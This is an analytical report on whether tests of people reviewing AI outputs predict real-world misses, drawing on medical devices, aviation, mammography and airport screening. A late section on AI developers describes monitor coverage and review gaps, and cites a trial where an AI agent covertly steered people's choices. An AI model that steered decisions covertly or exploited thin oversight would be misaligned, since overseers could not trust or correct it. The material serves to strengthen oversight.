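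## Whether test results predict failures in real use

If all 15 of the clinic's doctors catch the planted heart attack, the clinic would like to believe that they will catch the next real one. Missing a real one would be a field failure, which is an error in real use where a reviewer lets a bad AI output take effect. The test supports the clinic's belief only if its results carry over to ordinary work. There is very little direct evidence that such results carry over, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

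### Two kinds of prediction

A test might predict only which tasks reviewers fail most often, or it might also predict how often they fail them. Suppose doctors in the test miss 40% of emergencies and 30% of wrong doses. If they miss 20% and 15% at work, the test overstated both rates but ranked the two tasks correctly. If they miss 25% and 45% at work, the average is 35%, as in the test, but a clinic that used the test results to focus on emergencies has put its effort into the wrong task.

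Test results can show which task to improve first if the tasks rank in the same order by failure rate in real use. A clinic that wants to show that its doctors miss no more than 4% of emergencies also needs the miss rate in the test to be close to the rate in real use.

Complaints and incident reports are a poor way to check either kind of prediction. In the clinic's earlier estimates, doctors missed a larger share of emergencies (40%) than of wrong doses (30%). But wrong doses are more common in the drafts, so doctors would let through 60 wrong doses a year but only 20 missed emergencies. Judging by complaints, the clinic would probably conclude that doctors are worse at catching wrong doses than emergencies, even if the test had measured both perfectly. To make a fair comparison, the clinic needs to know how many drafts contained each error, including errors nobody complained about.

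### Medical devices after they go on sale

No published study appears to have compared the results of human factors validation tests, task by task, with the complaints, adverse event reports or recalls that followed. Outsiders rarely see the tests. According to *The usability of ventilators*, the tests that manufacturers run for the FDA are often confidential and qualitative, and are not meant to reach statistical significance.

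*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. The study used GPT-4.1 to read the public summaries of 1,227 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices and 1,841 reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. About 27% of the summaries mentioned a test of how people performed with the device, rather than a test of the device alone. If those tests had prevented many field failures, the tested devices should have gone longer than the others before their first report of a human factors problem.

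The rate of first reports did not clearly differ between devices with and without such a test. It was 37% higher for devices with one (hazard ratio 1.37), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 3.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% lower to about three times as high.

Li and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and it is weak evidence against testing. Companies may well test people more often when a device is hard to use. The category was also broad, and included a device whose maker had measured how much readings varied between operators. Most importantly, they recorded whether a company had mentioned a test, not what the test found or what the company fixed afterwards.

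Problems with an earlier device were a much better predictor. Most new devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an older one. When the older device had an adverse event report, the hazard ratio for a human factors report on the new one was about 12 (4.6 to 33). Popularity may explain some of this, since a widely sold product line will attract more reports of every kind. Still, a clinic choosing a drafting system should ask for the test results and ask what went wrong with the previous version.

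Two studies of recalls looked at clinical evidence, not tests of users. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. This suggests some validation is better than none, though most of the recalls were for wrong diagnoses or measurements by the device.

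The other study is less encouraging. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that Mooghali and colleagues followed 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall. Few features of the devices or their main clinical studies were associated with recalls. The studies had typically followed patients for six to nine months, whereas the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. If studies lasting months give little warning of such problems, an hour-long test in a simulated inbox will probably give little warning of failures in real use.

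Recalls and reports are unreliable measures of what happens in use. *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump* notes that the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports on infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and that other research puts the true number of device incidents well above official counts. Manufacturers also misclassify reports. Li and colleagues reviewed a case that the manufacturer had filed as an injury, although the patient, a 78-year-old woman with a stroke, had vomited, stopped breathing and died during an MRI scan. The position of the surveillance camera had kept staff from seeing her distress.

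### The Boeing 737 MAX

A clear example of a test that missed a fatal problem comes from aviation and involved conventional software rather than AI. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing needed to know what pilots would do if MCAS activated when it should not. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Boeing tried to find out.

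In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing assumed that trained pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes moving two cutout switches. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

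Boeing wanted to learn how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a cause. But besides activating MCAS, a faulty angle sensor sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The simulator tests left out the stick shaker and the alerts.

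On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 faced several problems at once. The left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right, the captain's stick shaker (a stall warning) was active, and his airspeed and altitude readings were wrong. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.

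On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave an even more extreme reading and set off similar alerts. This crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

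The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB said its report did not analyse what the pilots should have done. The report also does not show that a fuller test would have prevented the accidents. On the flight before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. Their captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return, and then returned them to cutout and left them there. The crew landed safely. A test that included every alert but only a few crews might therefore have gone well.

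Boeing identified the right task but got the scenario wrong. The clinic could make the same mistake with its ibuprofen error, which it created by deleting apixaban from the AI's copy of the record. This reproduces the bad draft but not the other problems that might accompany it in practice. If the real cause were a broken link to the hospital's records, other patients' medicines would be missing too, pharmacists would be ringing with questions and the record might take a minute to load. At least one scenario should start with the fault itself and include all its other effects on the doctor's morning.

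### Predictions against crews in a simulator

Nuclear engineers have tested predictions of human error more systematically, although against simulated accidents rather than real ones. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, organisations from ten countries evaluated human reliability analysis, the methods engineers use to estimate how often operators will fail. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), 14 crews worked through the accidents in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do without knowing their results.

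The accidents were a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a total loss of feedwater, each in an easy version and a hard one. In the hard version of the feedwater accident, two of the three water-level gauges stuck slightly above 12% when the true level was zero. The crew was instructed to start emergency cooling when two gauges fell below 12%, so a crew that trusted the gauges and followed the instructions literally would never have started it. The operators were in much the same position as a doctor whose screen shows an out-of-date medicine list.

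Fourteen crews were too few to judge most of the numerical predictions. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) explains that when no crew failed at an action, the results ruled out only failure probabilities above about 0.1. Such results would have been consistent with a prediction of one failure in 20 attempts and also with a prediction of one in 5,000. The clinic would have the same difficulty confirming a low miss rate with 15 doctors.

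The researchers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty, taking into account how close crews came to missing a deadline and how much trouble they had on the way. No crew failed at any of three actions in the tube rupture, yet observers saw clear differences in how hard the crews found them. Such rankings are partly subjective, but the clinic has good reason to keep its notes on hesitation and close calls, because two tasks with perfect scores may differ greatly in difficulty.

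Crews also varied a lot in how they handled the same accident. Small differences in their first actions changed the state of the plant, which changed the alarms they saw next. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* suggests that analysts may pay too little attention to this. It also notes that several crews who missed the study's deadlines later brought the accident under control, so missing a deadline in the simulator did not always mean that a crew had failed to keep the plant safe.

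### Two teams, two sets of problems

A test can hardly predict failures in real use if a second team testing the same product would find different problems. In the late 1990s, Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, asked nine teams to test the email service Hotmail independently. Molich and colleagues reported in *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (2004) that the teams found 310 different problems. Of these, 232 (75%) appeared in only one team's report, and only two appeared in six or more reports.

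The teams chose their own tasks, which explains some of the disagreement. But evaluators disagree even when they watch the same sessions. In a 1998 experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators studied the same recordings of four people using a program. They identified 93 problems. All four evaluators noticed only 20% of them, while 46% were each noticed by just one evaluator. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The Evaluator Effect* (2001) reviewed 11 studies and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

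These studies probably exaggerate the difficulty for the clinic. Molich's teams were looking for anything that might trouble a user, while the clinic plants a known error and defines in advance what counts as catching it. Two observers should seldom disagree about whether a doctor told the man with chest pain to call an ambulance. Teams would instead differ in which errors they planted. One might plant an error about a heart attack, which most of the doctors catch, and another an error about a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, which most of them miss. Both would report a miss rate for "emergencies", but the rates would be very different.

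### Mammography software in trials and in practice

Mammography has one of the longest records of how people work with software that checks images. In 1998, the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. Early results were promising. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) found that the software marked 77% of the cancers that radiologists had missed on old mammograms but that a panel thought they should have followed up. Freer and Ulissey (2001) reported that the marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 in a study of 12,860 screening mammograms.

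Computer-aided detection was disappointing in routine mammography screening. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined about 626,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists.

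| Study | Measure | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% (difference not significant) |
| Fenton and colleagues | Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Cancers detected (sensitivity) | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.4% | 91.6% |

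In Fenton's study, the rate of biopsies also rose by about 20%. In Lehman's study, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with the software and some without it. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high when they used it.

The design of the early study may explain part of the gap. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists read each mammogram before looking at the software's marks, so the marks could only add to what they had found. A busy radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully. The later studies were observational, so differences between facilities could also have affected the results, but they don't show the large benefit the early work had suggested.

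Recent AI systems have done better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) followed about 463,000 women through routine screening at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. The radiologists could choose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Sweden's MASAI trial avoided that problem by assigning more than 100,000 women at random. In 2025, it reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 5.0 with the standard two readers. AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. Results in 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), although this difference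 could be due to chance.

Promising early results failed to carry over for one generation of software but appear to have carried over for the next. The newer systems are much more accurate, and in MASAI the AI not only marked images but also decided which mammograms needed two readers. But these figures measure how many cancers people and software find together, not how often radiologists catch a cancer that the AI has missed, which was the question in Taib's experiment. Overall detection could improve while radiologists got worse at catching the AI's misses, and a hospital that tracked only the total would not notice.

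### Checks that people carry out in name only

A test can also fail to predict real use because people at work do a different task from the one tested. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines independently before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these.

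| How nurses did the required check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| With the first nurse sharing information that could influence the second | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses did some form of the check more than 90% of the time, so an auditor would have found good compliance. But when the second nurse already knew what to expect, errors were about as common and as serious as when one nurse checked alone. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, perhaps because they did so when something worried them.

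If the hospital had tested two nurses working independently in a quiet room, it would have measured a check that rarely happened on its wards. The clinic could make the same mistake with task 5, in which a doctor asks a colleague about a doubtful draft. In a test, the colleague might get the message and the record with no comment. At work, the doctor is more likely to say, "This looks fine to me, doesn't it?" The test should use whichever version the clinic saw when it observed its doctors.

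### Knowing that it is a test

People often behave better when they know someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured this in a Canadian hospital, where electronic dispensers recorded every use of soap or hand sanitiser. Staff used hallway dispensers in an auditor's view 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of view. An auditor's count would therefore have greatly overstated how often staff normally cleaned their hands.

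Opening a patient's record similarly takes a little effort and is easy for an observer to see. A camera or a log might affect the doctor less than a person in the room would.

People can make worse judgements in a test than in real use. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine radiologists to reread mammograms they had read for real patients. On average, the radiologists had done better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and had differed less from one another. Perhaps they tried harder when a patient's health depended on the answer. Soh and colleagues took a more favourable view of test sets in *Screening Mammography: Test Set Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting* (2013).

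The clinic cannot correct for the effect of observation by adding a few points to its miss rate. A doctor in the test may be more likely than usual to open the record (task 2) but less likely to think hard about what he finds there (task 3). These effects could cancel out in the total and still lead the clinic to rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

Making a test setting more realistic helps less than one might expect. In *Detectability of use errors in summative usability tests of medical devices*, Marcilly, Schiro and colleagues (2024) had 140 people use an auto-injector for severe allergic reactions in either a highly realistic setting or a simpler one that a manufacturer would consider acceptable. The setting did not change the total number of errors, but it did affect whether certain errors appeared.

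*Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* (Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues, 2024) compared two tests of a monitor that estimates an anaesthetised patient's pain. In the realistic test, doctors and nurses acted as they would in real life while an observer watched through one-way glass. In the simple test, they looked at screenshots and told the observer what they would do. The realistic test produced 14 errors and the simple test 17, with the same number of severe errors in each. One explanation for the similar results is that the task was mostly interpreting a display, which looked the same in both tests.

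This is mildly encouraging for the clinic, because much of a reviewer's work is also reading and interpreting. The clinic may not need an elaborate mock consulting room to test whether doctors recognise apixaban. But it does need to include the telephone, the queue and the second window to test whether they look for apixaban at all. Neither experiment compared its results with errors on real wards, so they show only that two kinds of test can agree.

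### Why results fail to carry over

The gap between test and work has at least five causes, and they do not all push the miss rate in the same direction.

| Cause | Example | Likely effect on the miss rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scenarios | Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without the alerts that a sensor fault would bring | Too low |
| Unrealistic frequency of errors | One draft in 41 contains a planted error, but the AI misses an emergency in only one draft in 2,000 | Too low, because people miss more of what they rarely see |
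| Observation | Hospital staff cleaned their hands more often in view of an auditor | Too low for skipped checks, possibly too high for judgements |
| Short duration | An hour's session cannot show what a year of sound drafts does to a doctor's habits | Probably too low |
| Change in the AI or its users | A new model makes different errors, or a locum arrives who has never seen the software | Unknown |

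Adding more participants will not remove any of these. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014) argue in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* that no number chosen in advance can guarantee a reliable assessment, because reliability depends on how well the particular participants reveal problems. They were writing about faults in a device's interface, but the point applies even more strongly to a scenario left out of the test, because doctors cannot fail a scenario they are never given, however many take part.

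Change is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for pumps. Li and colleagues explain that, since 2024, the FDA's final guidance has let companies describe planned updates to an AI model in advance and then make them without a new submission. An update can change the model's errors without changing the screen. Better automation can also make the remaining human steps more important. Kardjadj (2026), in *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics*, makes this point about portable laboratory tests, in which a machine does nearly everything but a badly taken swab still produces a false negative. If the clinic's AI stopped making obvious errors, the doctors would have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones might mostly be warnings the AI had left out.

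### Tests that exist to find faults

Defenders of validation testing would say that much of this criticism faults the test for failing to predict failure rates, which is not its purpose. The FDA wants the test to find dangerous use errors, and considers their probability so hard to determine that it presumably doesn't expect a test with 15 people to reveal it. Wiklund, Kendler and Strochlic, who write about usability testing for practitioners, similarly present it as a way to learn whether a device poses risks that its maker should reduce before selling it. On this view, a disagreement between the test results and later failure rates doesn't mean the test is defective.

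A test can justify fixing a problem even if its error rate doesn't match the rate in real use. In the FDA's example of the infusion line, the company should fix the confusing screen whether the true error rate is 5% or 25%.

It answers the 737 MAX case less well. Boeing's simulator tests were meant only to check how pilots would respond to a hazard, and they failed at that because the scenario was incomplete. A test meant to find faults still has to include the conditions in which the faults appear, so it must correctly identify which tasks people will fail, even if it doesn't estimate how often they will fail.

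A company that defends its test by saying it was never meant to measure how often reviewers miss errors cannot then cite a pass as evidence that they rarely miss them. This matters especially for reviewers of AI outputs, who will still miss some bad drafts however good the test is.

### What a pass and a fail justify believing

If all 15 doctors catch the emergency, the clinic can believe that this check has no major fault under the tested conditions, and that the doctors can recognise this emergency when they read the message properly. It should not conclude that they will catch 95% of emergencies at work, or draw any conclusions about the tasks it did not test.

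As a rough calculation, suppose the clinic starts out thinking that its check for emergencies is equally likely to be sound or badly flawed. If the test reproduced ordinary work exactly, 15 clean results would make it almost certain that the check is sound. But suppose there is a one in five chance that the test leaves out whatever makes the check fail at work. A flawed check would then pass about one time in five, and a sound one nearly always, so after a clean result the probability that the check is flawed would still be about one in six (0.2 ÷ 1.2). Testing 150 doctors would barely reduce that probability, because they would all face the same incomplete scenario. The clinic would do better to spend the money on a second scenario, preferably written by people who had no part in the first.

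A pass also applies only to the version of the AI that the doctors reviewed, so it doesn't cover the system the clinic uses after the supplier changes the model.

A fail is easier to act on than a pass. If six doctors miss the emergency, the clinic knows that its own staff can miss one under conditions that resemble their work. It does not know that they will miss 40% of real emergencies, and the test may have caused some of the misses. But it can ask the six what happened and check whether the same cause exists on an ordinary day. If four of them stopped reading after the request for antacid tablets because the screen cut off the rest of the message, the clinic can look at the real screen that afternoon. If the real screen also cuts off the message, the clinic should fix it without waiting to learn how often doctors miss emergencies at work.

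## Checking reviewers at work and revising the list of tasks

Doctors who open patients' records in a simulated inbox test may no longer do so in ordinary work six months later. The clinic can check by planting known errors in live work, as airports do, or by studying the data that ordinary work leaves behind. It should also use what it learns to revise its list of tasks.

### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

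Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections of fictitious items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The projections appeared in 2.9% of bags. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, auditors also tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items and a larger share of the projected ones. Screeners who did better on projections also did better on covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds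 of passing for each standard deviation in projection score.

This is good evidence that planted errors in live work measure a real skill. However, it comes from one airport, and an earlier study found the link in only one of two data sets. The evidence also suggests that the clinic should trust comparisons, such as this month against last month, more than the miss rate itself, which will probably be too low.

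One reason is that some projections look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 projected images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Familiarity with the images may matter more. At Buser's airport, detection of projected items improved over the four years, but nobody can tell whether screeners got better at finding weapons or had learned to recognize the images.

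Individual scores also take a long time to become reliable. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 projections before 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. Reaching 90% took between 357 and 728 projections. If the clinic planted an error in one of every 200 drafts, its 12 doctors would see 500 planted errors a year, or about 42 each. Reaching 100 per doctor would take more than two years, so the clinic should not use the scores to rank or punish anyone.

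The group result would be much more useful. With 500 planted errors split equally between emergencies, doses and missing warnings, a measured miss rate of 30% for one type would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 37%, or somewhat wider because each doctor reviews several of the errors. At 90 seconds a draft, reviewing these drafts would take about 12 hours of doctors' time a year.

The planted emergencies would outnumber the 50 that the AI misses. Airports partly want this effect, because people are more likely to find a target when targets are more common. But the clinic would only be measuring how well its doctors do while the programme runs. If it stopped planting errors, their performance might slip, and the last good result would be misleading.

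A programme can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had turned projection off on some new X-ray machines for long periods because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results. GAO later reported that TSA had issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

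### Covert tests and laboratory samples

Projection tests only how well screeners read the X-ray image. A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including bag searches and pat-downs. Projection may also lead screeners to assume that a bag is safe once they learn that an item was not fictitious, and covert tests guard against this. Similarly, a tester could write to the clinic as a patient, which would test the AI, the doctor and the receptionist together.

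The main difficulty is keeping the tests secret. In 2015, a contractor repeated TSA's covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. The results are classified, but TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) describes the changes that followed. Airports may no longer recruit testers from their own staff, and they must vary the time and day of the tests. A separate inspection team tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word spreads as soon as one checkpoint finds out. In a clinic with 12 doctors, word would probably spread within hours. The clinic could plant different errors for different doctors and discard a result if the doctor had already heard about that error.

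American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Hiding the right answer prevents staff from copying it, but they may still take extra care if they recognise the sample as a test. One clear advantage the clinic could copy is that no patient is waiting for the result of a test sample.

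### Keeping planted errors away from patients

An airport can safely project an image of a bomb onto the scan of a real passenger's bag because the image can't hurt anyone, but a planted draft could harm a patient who receives it. The safest course is therefore to invent the patient too, with a message, a record and a reply address that leads to a mailbox the clinic controls, so that no patient receives the antacid advice if a doctor approves it.

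Doctors do more than send replies, so the safeguard has to cover their other actions. The invented patient's telephone number should reach a tester, who can end the exercise before anyone sends an ambulance. The software should block prescriptions and referrals in that patient's name. The clinic should also suspend the programme when it is short of staff, because time spent on invented patients makes real patients wait longer.

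Planting an error in a real patient's draft would be more realistic than inventing a patient, especially in a small clinic where doctors know their patients. When the doctor clicked "send", the software would have to hold the reply, reveal the error and show the original draft for a fresh review, much as screeners re-examine the bag. The program that sends replies should have no access to planted drafts, so that a crash would delay the patient's answer instead of sending a dangerous one. But a delay could kill someone with chest pain, so the clinic should use invented patients for every critical error and altered drafts only for minor ones, if at all.

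Doctors should know that the clinic plants errors, but they must treat every message as real until the software reveals otherwise, because a doctor who guesses that a frightening message is a test could ignore a real heart attack. Before the first live session, a tester should approve every planted draft and confirm that none leaves the system.

### What override rates leave out

The clinic's software already records the override rate, which is how often doctors reject or change drafts. A low rate can mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking. The next table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 drafts and an override rate of 2%.

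| | Good AI, careful doctor | Poor AI, careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Sound drafts changed | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong drafts among the 980 approved | 2 | 82 |

An audit would distinguish the two cases. If a second doctor carefully checked 100 approved drafts from each, that doctor would find about eight errors in the careless case and probably none in the careful one.

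Time spent reviewing is another useful clue. A doctor who approves a 200-word draft four seconds after opening it has not read it properly. A long time proves much less, since the doctor may have been on the phone. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose using software to track how long AI researchers spend reviewing AI-generated work, but warn that time doesn't measure the quality of the work or the mental effort. They also expect privacy objections. The clinic could avoid some of these by recording only when a doctor opens the draft, opens the patient's record and clicks "send".

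Random audits will rarely find the worst errors. By the earlier estimates, doctors let through 20 missed emergencies per 100,000 replies, so an audit of 500 replies would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one. The clinic should therefore add targeted audits that cover, for example, every reply to a message that mentions chest pain and every reply that recommends a painkiller to someone on a blood thinner.

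### Where each defect came to light

Chan and colleagues also suggest keeping a record of defects in AI-generated work. For a sample of outputs, the company would note what kind of human review took place, how severe any defect was, and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or in use. The clinic's earlier estimates would give this record for one year:

| Error | Found in review | Found after review, before harm | Found in use | Miss rate |
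|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 140 | 48 | 12 | 30% |
| Missed emergency | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40% |

This is much more informative than a count of complaints, because it includes the errors that doctors caught. It also shows how much the clinic depends on pharmacists and patients to catch wrong doses.

However, the record contains only defects that somebody found. If a man dies at home and nobody connects his death with the clinic's reply, the case never appears. If all ten harmful emergencies went unrecorded, the apparent miss rate would fall from 40% to 25%, and the clinic would look safer because its worst failures were missing. If doctors fix drafts without reporting the errors, the miss rate looks too high because the record leaves out errors they caught. A button that lets the doctor mark an edit as "wrong or unsafe" would help record those errors.

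Chan and colleagues consider this record the most laborious of their oversight measures. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect, and later checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. A clinic with little time could start by recording only critical errors.

### Human review at AI developers

Companies that develop AI face the same problem on a far larger scale, because AI agents now do much of their research and engineering. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research collected what these companies have disclosed about human review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review at most about one in a million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal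 platform. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' internal coding sessions went to human review.

Human review could still work when people see only a small number of the flagged transcripts, because most flags may be false alarms and AI systems filter and summarise the transcripts first. If ten a week were serious and the filter always put them among the 50 that people see, the reviewers could catch every one. Whether they do depends on how well the filter chooses and how well the people judge, and Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or of human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

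Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, across all the agents' work and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. This is a good idea, but the definition of a missed flaw needs tightening. They count a flaw as missed if neither a monitor nor a person identifies it, so a flaw that a monitor flagged but no person opened would apparently count as caught.

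Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, the filter passes 20 of those to people, and people recognise 15. If people found none of the 20 flaws that the monitors missed, the proposed measure would give a miss rate of 20%. But people recognised only 15 of the 100, and the 60 flagged flaws that nobody opened might still be in a queue. The company should publish the count at each stage. People recognised three quarters of the flaws they saw, so this company should improve its filter before it retrains its reviewers.

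The second proposed measure concerns large decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. Testers would slip deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents among the real ones and record what share of the flawed ones people override. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure needs a baseline, because people would have chosen some of those options anyway.

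Like the clinic's test, this measure needs sound proposals for comparison. Decisions of this kind are rare. A company that makes 20 a year could hardly plant more than two or three flawed proposals without arousing suspicion, so it would take many years to estimate a rate. Realistic exercises based on past decisions would give results sooner. As in the clinic, nobody should be able to carry out a planted proposal by mistake.

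Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long people take to review a flag and fix the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A test that ended when the reviewer noticed the problem would have recorded a quick success. A large number of flags can also delay review. At 50 reviews a week, a burst of 5,000 would take almost two years to clear, though a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency.

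### When to test again

A new AI model can change the reviewer's job even if the screen stays the same. The FDA describes the analysis of use-related risks as a "living document" that companies should update as they discover new hazards. However, it asks for only a short statement when a company improves the algorithm in its gut-growth software, so a company could easily conclude that reviewers don't need another test.

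The evidence that reviewers adapt to an AI's pattern of errors is indirect, but it supports retesting. Taib's readers found fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked, so a new version that leaves different cancers unmarked would probably change which ones readers miss. Dratsch's radiologists kept following a system that started well and then got worse. The airport screeners may have become familiar with the projected items. The best way to settle the question would be to follow the same reviewers through an update, which none of these studies did.

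A better model can leave patients no safer if the doctors checking its replies become less watchful. Suppose an update halves the emergencies that the clinic's AI misses, from 50 a year to 25. If the doctors' miss rate doubles from 40% to 80%, 20 dangerous replies still get through each year. A fall in vigilance that large may be unlikely, but the clinic would not detect it by testing only the model.

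The clinic can't run a full test every time its supplier adjusts the software. It could instead give the old and new models the same set of past messages, including a few hundred real emergencies, and compare their serious errors. If the new model makes a kind of error that the doctors have not faced in a test, or leaves out warnings more often, the clinic should test the doctors on those errors before the update goes live. If the errors look much the same, it can install the update and, for a few weeks, watch more closely how many planted errors the doctors catch.

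The clinic should also retest the affected tasks when the screen, the records that the AI can read or the number of messages per doctor changes. For the ongoing programme, Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The clinic should likewise replace easy errors but keep a few errors of constant difficulty, because otherwise a harder set would make the doctors seem to have got worse.

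### Adding, dropping and re-ranking tasks

TSA's covert tests show how a list of tasks can stop matching the risks. In 2017, only one of the 30 test scenarios used by one TSA office involved the faster screening lane for passengers considered low-risk, although TSA's own risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through that lane. GAO found that officials had relied mainly on professional judgement and had not written down why they chose each scenario. The same office did two things worth copying. It changed its scenarios every six months, and after each failure its testers recorded which task had failed, at which step and why.

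The clinic could review its list every six months as well, and immediately after a serious incident, using these rules:

| What the clinic learns | What it should do with the list |
|---|---|
| A dangerous AI error gets past a doctor, even if a pharmacist catches it | Add that error and the task that should have caught it, if the pair is missing |
| Another clinic with the same software reports such an error | Add the pair unless the clinic can show that it cannot happen there |
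| The AI starts doing something new, such as suggesting prescriptions | Repeat the task analysis for that function before switching it on |
| New data change an estimated error rate or miss rate | Recalculate the expected harm and re-rank, but keep every critical pair |
| Doctors keep catching a critical error | Test it less often, but do not drop it |
| A tested software block or a withdrawn function makes the error impossible | Drop the pair, record the reason and restore it if the software changes |

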